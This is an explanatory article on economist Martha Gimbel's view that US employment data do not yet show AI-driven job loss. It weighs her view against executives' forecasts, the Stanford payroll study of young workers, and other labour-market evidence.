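# Martha Gimbel on predictions of mass job loss from AI

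## Who is Martha Gimbel, and which predictions is she answering?

Martha Gimbel is an American economist and the executive director of the Budget Lab at Yale, a research center that estimates the effects of US federal policy. Since October 2025 she has also often commented in the press on whether AI is destroying office jobs. So far she has said that the US employment data do not show this. Reporters were asking because the heads of several AI companies had begun to forecast, with numbers and dates, that white-collar work (office work, done mostly at a computer) would soon need far fewer people.

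Gimbel's background is in labor economics and government. She studied classics and economics at Brown University and took a master's degree in economics at the University of California, San Diego. She was research director at Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Its staff profile, *Martha Gimbel*, lists her earlier posts as economist at the Council of Economic Advisers (the president's in-house economic staff), senior policy adviser to the Secretary of Labor, and research director at Congress's Joint Economic Committee. She later returned to the Council as a senior adviser. In April 2024 she founded the Budget Lab at Yale Law School with Natasha Sarin and Danny Yagan; all three had worked on economic policy in the Biden administration. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing the math on federal policy*, the lab publishes quick estimates of the effects of tax cuts, tariffs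 and other measures, often over longer periods than the usual ten years, and posts its methods and code online.

Some of Gimbel's thinking about economics was on record before she joined the debate about AI and jobs. In Statecraft's *How to Wrangle the President's Economists*, an interview from the week after the lab opened, she said that academic economists try above all not to be wrong, while government economists have to produce something useful in time for a decision and be open about how uncertain it is. She volunteered that she had made a bad forecast in March 2020, when she expected a recession that would be very hard to escape, and that the recovery came much more easily. She also argued twice for properly funding the government's statistical agencies.

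### The forecasts

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 28 May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (May 2026 to May 2030). Later retellings often lose parts of this wording. Amodei said "could", and he was referring to half of entry-level office jobs, not half of all office jobs. The unemployment figure is the more drastic part, since the US rate was 4.2% in June 2026.

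Axios also described how employers might first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling vacant ones, and only after that replace existing staff with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. If that order is right, hiring would fall before layoffs began. Amodei knew that critics would call his warning hype from someone with a product to sell. He suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, which the government would redistribute, and admitted that the tax was not in his financial interest.

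Amodei renewed the forecast in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI. He begins with how labor markets adapted to earlier technology. Machines first took over parts of farm work, and farmers became more productive and better paid. When machines could do nearly all of it, people moved into factories and later into offices. He writes that AI could follow the same course, but "I would bet pretty strongly against it."

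Amodei gives four reasons. AI is improving faster than people can retrain. It is advancing across so much mental work that a junior financial analyst who loses a job cannot simply move into law or consulting. It moves from less skilled to more skilled work in each field, so the people it affects first may be those with lower intellectual ability, which retraining does little to change. And the gaps in AI's abilities that would usually leave work for people tend to close within months, once AI companies find them and train the next model on them. Amodei grants that speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not stop the labor market from eventually recovering, so the case for lasting job loss rests on the other three reasons.

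In the essay, Amodei agrees that AI is probably not displacing jobs right now, and says that some readers missed his time range and thought he was claiming it was. He also says the range already allows for slow adoption, because AI technically able to do most or all jobs might be only one or two years away, but businesses will take longer to put it to use. The first remedy he proposes is accurate, real-time data on job displacement. His position is close to Gimbel's on the current state of the labor market and the need to watch it. They differ over how much confidence anyone should have in a forecast for the next few years.

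Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set a much shorter deadline in February 2026. In a *Financial Times* interview quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he predicted human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and said that AI would fully automate most of their tasks within 12 to 18 months, or between about February and August 2027. His claim was about tasks, but the headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, referred to "all white-collar work", which is a considerably larger claim. A lawyer who hands most tasks to software may still have a job, perhaps with more work, and Suleyman gave no figure for employment. Angelo also reports other executives' warnings, including a prediction by Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, that AI would halve the number of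 white-collar jobs in the United States.

### How Anthropic's account changed in 2026

By the spring Amodei was stressing a different possibility. At an Anthropic event on financial services in New York on 5 May 2026, he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports Amodei's argument that if AI automates 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive.

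Whether that saves the jobs depends on demand. Suppose each lawyer can do ten times as much work. Law firms will then need as many lawyers as before only if clients want ten times as much legal work. If clients want five times as much, firms will need half as many lawyers.

Amodei had already made this argument in his January essay, which uses the same 90% example to explain what normally happens when machines take over part of a job, just before he bets against it happening with AI. In May he gave the argument more weight, but he still added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption". Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei had either changed his view because of new evidence or found that alarm had become a political liability, but nothing Amodei said that day shows which.

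In June the emphasis moved back towards job loss. In a policy framework, Anthropic (2026) said that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology", though it could not say how much. Its proposals depend on how high unemployment rises. At around 5%, Anthropic recommends preparation, including investment accounts for all Americans and insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. At around 10%, the bottom of Amodei's 2025 range, it recommends longer unemployment benefits and would support rules to slow displacement. A further tier covers worse outcomes. Anthropic also concedes that it cannot confidently forecast AI capabilities even a few years ahead, which makes it hard to have much confidence in a five-year forecast of their effect on jobs.

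Then in July Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay on X that took a view similar to Gimbel's. He wrote that he did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, summarizes the evidence. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest in decades. Unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. McCrory's explanation is that AI is very good at some things and poor at others, so every occupation in the Labor Department's catalog includes tasks that Claude does not handle. He also did not expect AI to have raised unemployment noticeably by the following summer.

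McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young workers had softened in the occupations where AI use is heaviest, but he found this hard to separate from the effects of the slowdown after the pandemic, higher interest rates and remote work, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of the essay. He also acknowledged that AI that automates research itself could change the picture entirely.

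Lichtenberg concludes that the data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original scenario. That is fair for the early end of Amodei's range, May 2026, when unemployment was far below 10%, but premature for the rest. McCrory's forecast reaches only to the summer of 2027, and Amodei's range extends almost three years beyond that, so both could turn out to be right.

### The measures behind the argument

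McCrory's comparison requires a ranking of occupations, for which economists use AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already being used to do. Some estimates count tasks that language models could speed up in principle. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* defines a narrower measure, "observed exposure", in which an occupation scores higher if AI could in theory do its tasks, if people use Claude for those tasks, if they do so for work, and if they tend to hand the tasks over completely instead of working through them with Claude.

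None of these scores measures whether jobs will be lost. An occupation with a high score could end up with fewer workers, the same number doing different things, or more workers. In an interview with Roytburg (2025) for *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real*, about the Budget Lab's first study, Gimbel called the confusion of exposure with job loss one of the biggest misconceptions in the debate. The article gives the example of radiologists, whom forecasters once thought certain to be replaced by automation. Radiologists now rely heavily on AI imaging tools, yet there are more of them than ever and they earn more.

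To see whether jobs are disappearing, Gimbel and her co-authors look at the occupational mix, meaning the share of all workers employed in each occupation. If 10 of every 1,000 workers are bookkeepers one year and 6 are a few years later, the mix has shifted away from bookkeeping, regardless of total employment. Her co-authors argue in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. But the mix would not change if every occupation shrank by the same proportion, which is one reason to look at unemployment as well.

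Both kinds of figure come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of US households behind the official unemployment rate. Interviewers ask whether people worked, in what occupation, and, if they did not work, whether they have been looking for a job. Someone who has given up looking does not count as unemployed. This survey will therefore measure the unemployment rate that Amodei predicts will reach 10–20%, and the tiers in Anthropic's policy framework depend on the same rate. His other claim is harder to check because no official US statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs, so researchers use substitutes such as young workers in highly exposed occupations.

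### Gimbel's commentary since October 2025

Gimbel thinks AI has had no large effect on US employment so far. She thinks it may still disrupt work, but expects clear, economy-wide effects to take years to appear. In the meantime, she wants researchers to keep measuring AI's effects and everyone else to respond to what they find.

Gimbel entered the debate on 1 October 2025 with *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It found no economy-wide disruption in the 33 months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Brookings article presenting the study opened with chief executives predicting white-collar "bloodbaths", the word Axios had used in its headline about Amodei's warning in May. Gimbel and her colleagues were answering a whole genre of predictions,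 of which Amodei's was the most prominent. In posts on the day of the study's release, Gimbel (2025) compared OpenAI's measure of exposure with Anthropic's and cautioned that the data were "still imperfect".

Her interview with Roytburg appeared the next day. She said, "Try to respond to AI with data, not emotion," and blamed the weak job market mainly on causes other than AI. She did not deny that AI was affecting some people, and spoke of "very specific impacts in very targeted populations".

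In November she recorded an episode of Macro Musings (2025), an economics podcast from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. In the episode, released on 15 December, she discussed the short-run and long-run effects of AI on work and why it is hard to tell which sectors AI will affect first. She also discussed the loss of two months of official labor-market data, which makes it harder to follow her advice to wait for the data.

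Gimbel's interview with Charter, a publication about work, seems to date from early 2026, when essays predicting "massive disruption" were circulating widely. By then the Budget Lab had published a further analysis, in which Gimbel and her co-authors called the anxiety about AI's present effects "largely speculative" and said they could not "explicitly determine what the future holds". The lab has kept updating its figures, and its analysis of 14 October 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), again found no clear sign that AI was affecting employment, seventeen months into the five-year period covered by Amodei's prediction.

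## Why does she think job losses will lag behind what AI can do?

Gimbel has a high opinion of AI. In February 2026, she and Kelsey Piper, a staff writer at The Argument, discussed AI and jobs on NPR, in an interview that the Illinois public radio station WGLT published as *How long until AI takes your job?* Asked why the subject had suddenly drawn attention outside the tech world, Gimbel said there "legitimately has been an acceleration in what the technology can do" over the previous couple of months. Piper said that six months earlier, people had compared AI to a graduate student who could run some analyses, but now programmers were telling her that they no longer really wrote code, only a description of what the code should do.

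### From capability to job losses

Gimbel disputes how quickly new AI abilities turn into lost jobs. The technology first has to spread through firms, a process called diffusion that includes the reorganization needed to use it. On NPR she said that IT policies, companies' worries about liability and the state of the economy affect the speed of diffusion, and that companies and workers need time to figure out how to use new tools.

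She did not spell out how each of these works, but an invented example shows the idea. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its invoices. Whoever is responsible for security has to give the agent access to the accounts. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the company bears the loss, so for some time a clerk will check the payments. Managers can do without the clerk only when they trust the agent enough to stop the checks and have found someone to handle the odd cases. By then, the agent may have been able to pay invoices correctly for two years.

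Gimbel made the same point to Ben Casselman for his New York Times article *Economists Once Dismissed the A.I. Job Threat, but Not Anymore* (3 April 2026). She called the debate "overly focused on what the technology can do" and gave two examples of slow adoption. Many hospitals kept health records on paper for decades after they could have digitized them, and videoconferencing existed for years before the pandemic forced companies to adopt it. The second example is less reassuring because it also shows that a long lag can end abruptly.

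There is some evidence of such a gap with AI. In *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, Rogelberg (2026) cites an MIT estimate from November 2025 that existing systems could do the tasks of nearly 12% of the workforce, and a PwC finding that 56% of companies were getting "nothing out of" AI. Casselman also quotes Greg Emerson, lead author of a Boston Consulting Group report, who said that companies were replacing whole jobs much more slowly than changing them, because replacement is harder to implement.

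The last obstacle Gimbel names is what customers will accept. She told NPR that someone might one day build a robot that could raise her child, but "I'm not having a robot raise my toddler". This seems to me the weakest part of her argument for office jobs. Parents care a great deal about who looks after their children, but few customers know who reconciles a company's accounts, and fewer would pay extra for a person to do it.

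### The weavers

Gimbel often compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. She agrees with economists who point out that new technology has raised living standards in the end, but on NPR she stressed how hard the period of disruption can be. She said she was grateful to be better paid than weavers of that era and would not have wanted to be one of them.

The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century, by which time a weaver who was thirty in 1810 would have been seventy.

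As Rogelberg paraphrases Gimbel, trade restrictions during the Napoleonic Wars led mill owners to rush to invest in machines such as the power loom and the spinning jenny, which displaced workers. Both machines existed before the wars began. Gimbel thinks a recession could similarly push employers to adopt AI sooner. She reasons in much the same way about particular industries. In her interview with Charter, she said she worried a lot about arts, entertainment and media, where AI is already capable and employers were under economic strain before it arrived.

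If economic pressure can shorten the lag this much, nobody can predict its length from the history of earlier technologies, and Gimbel does not try to. She told Charter that job losses are probably not happening now but could still come next year, or in three or five years. She also objected to people who cite the Budget Lab's work to argue that workers need not worry about AI. "That is not my view," she said, adding that it would be unusual for technology to change without disrupting the labor market. She told Rogelberg that even people who expect an AI apocalypse for workers do not help by declaring it "here before it's here".

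Gimbel accepts that large job losses are possible but disputes the forecasts' timing. Her argument works well against Suleyman's forecast of 12 to 18 months. It is weaker against Amodei's range, which runs to 2030 and already allows for slow adoption.

### Piper's reply

Piper agreed on NPR that AI had not yet caused significant job losses, but said that most people who worry about AI are worrying about something else. Piper asked listeners to imagine that 10 million, or 100 million, students would enter the workforce in 2028, all "willing to work for pennies". The economy might become much wealthier, but the people competing with the newcomers would have good reason to be scared, and their lives would probably get worse unless the government acted decisively.

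Employment data from 2026 cannot rule this out, because they would look the same whether or not those workers were coming. The diffusion argument is relevant, since each of Piper's 100 million agents would need access to a company's systems and someone to answer for its mistakes. But the cheaper the labor, the more a company gains by solving those problems. A new company could also build around agents from the start and undercut older competitors that are still reorganizing. I am more doubtful of Piper's premise that the agents could do everything a graduate does, which is a question about capability rather than diffusion.

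If Gimbel is right about the lag, the government would have more time to prepare but less pressure to do so. Piper said Congress moved fast during the pandemic because the shock was sudden and hit a huge share of the public. If AI takes jobs gradually, Piper found it "very easy to imagine Congress not getting their act together". Gimbel had raised a similar worry earlier in the interview, when she asked whether the social safety net was ready for the disruption that might be coming.

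### Economists become less dismissive

Casselman found that most economists still shared Gimbel's view of the present but had begun to take large future job losses more seriously. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania did not think AI had hit the labor market yet, but said, "I think it's coming." Alex Imas of the University of Chicago had been fairly skeptical until late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through problems step by step. Others changed their minds over the winter of 2025–26, after trying AI agents and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

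One of them was Molly Kinder of Brookings, who had co-written the October 2025 study with Gimbel. Kinder told Casselman that she no longer needed anyone to do the basic research she used to hire college students and recent graduates for. This is a problem for the diffusion argument, because Kinder did not have to reorganize a company and could judge the results herself. No one had to lose a job either, since a manager in her position can choose not to hire the next assistant. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) looked for AI's effects in November and thought these might be appearing in slower hiring.

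The article also describes a survey of economists about the next five and 25 years. Most expected somewhat faster growth and no great departure from historical patterns. If AI improves rapidly, which they considered unlikely but plausible, they expected much faster growth, more inequality and the loss of millions of jobs. According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, they estimated that in this scenario the share of working-age people who have a job or are looking for one would fall from about 61.9% to 59.3% by 2030, its first time below 60% in over five decades. The unemployment rate would not include people who had given up looking for work.

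Gimbel said the pressing question about a technological shock is "how painful is it going to be?" Casselman's other interviewees thought this would depend on how fast the change comes and how many kinds of work it affects. If the change is slow, older workers can finish their careers and younger ones can train for something else. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who was about to take leave to join Anthropic, worried that unemployment insurance and retraining would not be enough. He said the safety net is meant to help people through temporary shocks, and this one might be permanent.

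### Do the old lags apply to AI agents?

Electricity is the usual example of slow diffusion. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners rebuilt their plants so each machine had its own motor. Computers also spread through offices for years before economists could find much effect on productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist and one of the more confident about AI's impact, told Casselman that such effects "sometimes take decades" but that he did not expect them to take that long this time.

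Part of the old lag clearly does not apply to AI agents, because companies can run them on computers they already own or rent, without rebuilding anything. By April, nearly one in five US companies told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and in some industries the rate was twice as high. Workers reported even more use, so some were probably using AI before their IT departments provided it.

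A willing employer can adopt AI very fast. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its researchers' daily work had changed substantially within the year, with many running several coding agents at once. Even at OpenAI, use was growing faster among researchers than on other teams, and people still set the research priorities and judged the results. OpenAI is about as favorable a case as there is, because its researchers build the tools and can fix them.

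Agents can also do much longer tasks than they could when Gimbel began commenting on AI and jobs. The standard measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best models were at about that level in March 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase each year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the way METR estimates how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But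 a systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

At this rate, a company that takes two years to reorganize around AI would finish with agents whose horizon is a hundred times longer than when it started. No earlier office technology improved that quickly while firms were still adopting it. Better agents could also shorten the lag by writing the software that connects them to a company's systems or by making fewer mistakes that people have to catch.

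METR's figures are for tasks, mostly in software, whose results a computer can check. Office work often can't be checked that way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the results useful. However, METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

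Real work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. In November OpenAI published figures on tasks its employees had given to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

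To replace a worker, an employer needs AI that succeeds much more than half the time, so Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success. Naam's ratios imply that the horizon for real work was only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same OpenAI model, a projection from METR's tasks gave a horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed. At METR's growth rate, 12 minutes would become two hours in a year and 20 hours in two years. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than such projections between June and October, but four months is a short record. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead.

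I think these figures support Gimbel's view of the next year or so. An agent that is reliable for 12 minutes at a time needs someone to divide up the work and check it, and companies have to decide who will do that. The figures support her view much less after that, because she assumes that firms adapt slowly to a tool, and AI may soon require less adaptation. She has not said how fast reliability on real work would have to improve for her to expect a shorter lag.

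The lag will probably also vary a great deal between jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs thinks the wave is only delayed, but the layoffs may never come all at once. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects the whole change to take "years and probably decades", with individual roles shifting suddenly at irregular intervals. People in one of those roles could lose their jobs within months, long before the national figures changed.

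## Why does she doubt that AI explains layoffs and weak hiring?

At the end of February 2026, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, laid off 4,000 people, about 40% of its staff. According to LeadDev, a publication for software managers, Dorsey said that the business was strong and that new "intelligence tools" had made smaller teams possible. About a week later, an interviewer on Bloomberg television brought up the cuts with Gimbel. The interview seems to have been recorded on 6 March, because she says that Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), published on 5 March, came out the day before.

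Gimbel had just said that people should separate "the vibes" about AI from the data. The interviewer replied that Dorsey's decision was "a data point", even allowing for some exaggeration about AI. The interviewer added that other executives said they had stopped refilling jobs because of AI.

Gimbel answered that executives' statements are a poor guide to the labor market, partly because so few employers make them. A local hardware store doesn't issue a statement when it lets someone go. Reporters then choose the most striking announcements, such as Dorsey's. She told Charter that a chief executive who expects business as usual tends not to get coverage.

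Executives also have reasons to blame technology, since shareholders want to hear that a company is investing in AI and becoming more productive. Speaking to Rogelberg, Gimbel parodied a CEO who admits fault instead, starting with "Hi, I'm a really bad CEO" and ending by asking shareholders for their continued trust after years of mismanagement. She told Charter that she did not mean all layoffs result from bad management, only that executives always have an incentive to describe them favorably.

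Even an executive who sincerely attributes layoffs to AI may be wrong. To know how many jobs AI eliminated at Block, Dorsey would need to know how many people the company would have employed without AI, and nobody can observe that.

The interviewer still had a point. Block did make the cuts, and Dorsey could be right about Block even though most companies announce nothing. Better evidence would be whether Block can keep up its output for a couple of years without rehiring. Until then, the cuts show only that Dorsey was willing to bet on AI or had some other reason to want a smaller company.

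### How many layoffs are due to AI?

Blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes has become known as AI washing. Axios reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has used the term, and that Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff called blaming AI "the lazy way out". Axios also cites a Resume.org survey in which almost 60% of hiring managers said they used AI as an excuse for layoffs or hiring freezes because it went over better with stakeholders.

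Counts of AI layoffs usually come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks the cuts that employers announce. Rogelberg reports an analysis of its figures by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers attributed 55,000 US job cuts, or 4.5% of the total, to AI and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. Oxford Economics suspected that earlier overhiring caused some of the cuts that employers attributed to AI.

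These figures support Gimbel's view that AI is not behind most layoffs, but they rely on companies' own explanations, which she tells people not to trust. AI washing would make the 4.5% figure too high, but the figure could also be too low, since a company may prefer not to say that software has replaced its staff. Amazon, for example, attributed its cuts of more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025 to reducing bureaucracy. If Dorsey's incentive to give his explanation is a reason to doubt it, Amazon's explanation calls for almost as much caution.

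AI can also cause layoffs without doing anyone's work. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, suggests that some companies cut staff to free up cash for AI investments. Such cuts are not evidence that AI can do the jobs. Human resources executives cited in the brief see AI's effects more in merged roles and in hiring that companies avoid, and the Challenger count leaves out jobs that companies never fill.

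### Other reasons for weak hiring

Employers in the United States have been laying off few people but also hiring few. Gimbel told Rogelberg that more realistic explanations than AI were the end of the pandemic hiring surge, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises, and political factors such as tariffs and lower immigration.

Most of these would reduce hiring. Higher interest rates make it more expensive to expand. A company that hired too many people in 2021 can shrink without layoffs by not replacing those who leave. Tariffs raise costs, and uncertainty about the next tariff gives companies a reason to put off decisions. Rogé Karma of The Atlantic emphasizes this uncertainty, which makes companies reluctant to invest in inexperienced staff. Lower immigration is a less obvious explanation for trouble finding work, because it slows job growth but also means fewer people compete for the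 jobs.

In the Bloomberg interview, Gimbel applied this reasoning to the February jobs report, which had just shown a loss of 92,000 jobs. She said strikes accounted for some of the loss, and those jobs should come back. About half of the remaining losses were in manufacturing, construction, mining and logging, which have only 16% of employment. Economists do not expect AI to affect these goods-producing industries in the same way as office work, so she suspected tariffs and a general weakening of the economy.

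The interviewer pointed out that the information sector had lost 11,000 jobs. That is 12% of the total loss, from a sector with only about 2% of US jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures. Its share of the losses was about six times its share of employment, compared with about three times for goods producers. By Gimbel's own comparison, the sector where AI job losses seem most likely did worse than the ones she had singled out.

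But one month's figures for a small sector are weak evidence. The loss was about 0.4% of the sector's jobs, and the sector includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies as well as software publishers. Gimbel told the interviewer that she would take notice if losses became concentrated in a few sectors that "look like AI". The February report supports her claim that AI did not cause most of that month's losses, but it is little help in judging whether AI caused some of those in the information sector.

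### Stanford's "canaries"

Interest rates and tariffs could explain why hiring is weak in general, but they less obviously explain a difference between two groups of young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found such a difference in August 2025. They called these workers canaries in the coal mine, after the birds miners took underground because gas would affect them first.

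The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The paper ranks occupations by AI exposure, based on GPT-4's ratings of their tasks, and divides them into five groups. It then compares how employment has changed for workers of different ages in each group since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

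They agree with Gimbel about the economy as a whole. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three, a decline of about 19% in the more exposed occupations relative to the rest.

This is where the study's headline figure of 19% comes from. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, so the figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the update, gives a value of 15% for the same measure in July 2025. The 13% and 16% in earlier press reports came from a different calculation, which adjusts for changes in each firm's overall employment.

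The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. So the study gives little support to executives who say that AI made them lay people off. It does fit the pattern Axios described in 2025, in which employers stop filling jobs before they cut staff.

The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, and experienced workers in the same exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

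The authors do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and two of their own checks give good reason for caution. One adjusts for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees. Before that adjustment, employment of young workers fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. After it, the relative fall was only about 9 points. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is especially good at what people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

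The other check compares the ADP sample with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In October 2025, Chandar (2025) wrote in *AI and Labor Markets* that data on the wider economy were unlikely to lead to meaningfully different conclusions, but the survey did lead to a different conclusion about the size of the effect.

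However, nearly all the disagreement between the ADP sample and the survey comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the survey, though the survey estimate is imprecise, with a range of 7 to 35 points. These industries matter most for forecasts about office jobs, so a small national average is less reassuring than it looks.

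### Did the decline start too early?

When Charter asked about these findings, Gimbel said they were still in dispute. Some economists thought the decline had come too quickly for AI to be the cause. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, so one would have expected the labor market to slow even without AI. Few people were relying on ChatGPT at work in November 2022.

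Two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, make the timing objection in more detail in *The Trouble with Timing* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026). A shorter version, *Looking for the Ladder*, also published by the group, points out that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. Employment would fall later than postings, as people left and employers did not replace them.

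They also argue that the 22–25 age group is unusually sensitive to a hiring freeze. A company with ten workers of each age from 22 to 25 has 40 workers in the group. If it hires nobody for a year and nobody leaves, the ten who were 25 turn 26, and the group shrinks to 30. Older groups also lose workers to the next group, but they gain workers from the one below. A freeze unrelated to AI could therefore look like a problem specific to the young.

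The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied to the interest-rate argument in February 2026 in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. In the August update, adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the 18-point decline. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods production, so it may miss some of the effect of the 2022 rate rises on office jobs.

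They partly conceded the point about timing. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later date makes AI a more plausible cause, but it also means that AI can't explain all of the 19% gap. Their firm-level estimates have since become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

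They have a better answer to the hiring-freeze argument. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, then fell back to roughly their 2018–19 position by November 2022. If this were only a correction, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling. They also see a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree.

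Gimbel's point about interest rates is therefore weaker now than when she made it. The timing is still a reason to doubt that AI caused the decline in 2022 and 2023. It is not a reason to doubt that AI has widened the gap since July 2025, because many more companies were using much better AI by then.

Remote work is a more promising alternative because it has lasted. In *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026), David Deming of Harvard says employers are less willing to hire beginners for remote jobs because they are harder to train from a distance. The New York Fed found that remote work explained rising unemployment among young graduates better than AI did. But in the Stanford data, adjusting for remote work reduces the decline only from about 18 points to 15. Gaines also cites a study of more than 21,000 US firms in which those investing most in AI increased their entry-level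 staff by 12% over the two years after adopting it. That is hard to reconcile with AI replacing beginners, although firms that were growing anyway may have had more money to spend on AI.

### Why other researchers find no effect

Researchers using the Current Population Survey have mostly found nothing like the Stanford result. In *AI and Jobs*, published by the Economic Innovation Group in August 2025, Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared unemployment across five levels of AI exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, the rate rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.94 among the least exposed. Exposed workers were not leaving the labor force in greater numbers or moving to less exposed occupations. Unemployment was rising slowly among young workers and recent graduates whether or not AI could do much of their work.

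They repeated the analysis with other measures of exposure and got broadly similar results, but two measures showed unemployment rising slightly faster among the most exposed, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. The Stanford researchers mainly use the measure that gave the 0.2 figure, so the choice of measure may explain a little of the disagreement, but not much.

According to Karma, the economist Ernie Tedeschi found that unemployment among young workers has risen most since June 2023 in the occupations least exposed to AI, such as construction and fitness training. Ozimek and Goldschlag found that the share of people aged 22 to 25 who have a job fell both for those with degrees and for those without, and if anything slightly more for those without. They think the real mystery is why young people of all kinds are doing badly. Gimbel told Karma that she was "very open to the possibility" of AI displacing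 entry-level workers, but that it was not showing up "anywhere in the data".

"Anywhere" is too strong, given the payroll records. Unemployment is also a poor test of a decline in hiring. The Current Population Survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted in any occupation. AI could therefore keep graduates from getting a first job as a programmer without raising unemployment among programmers.

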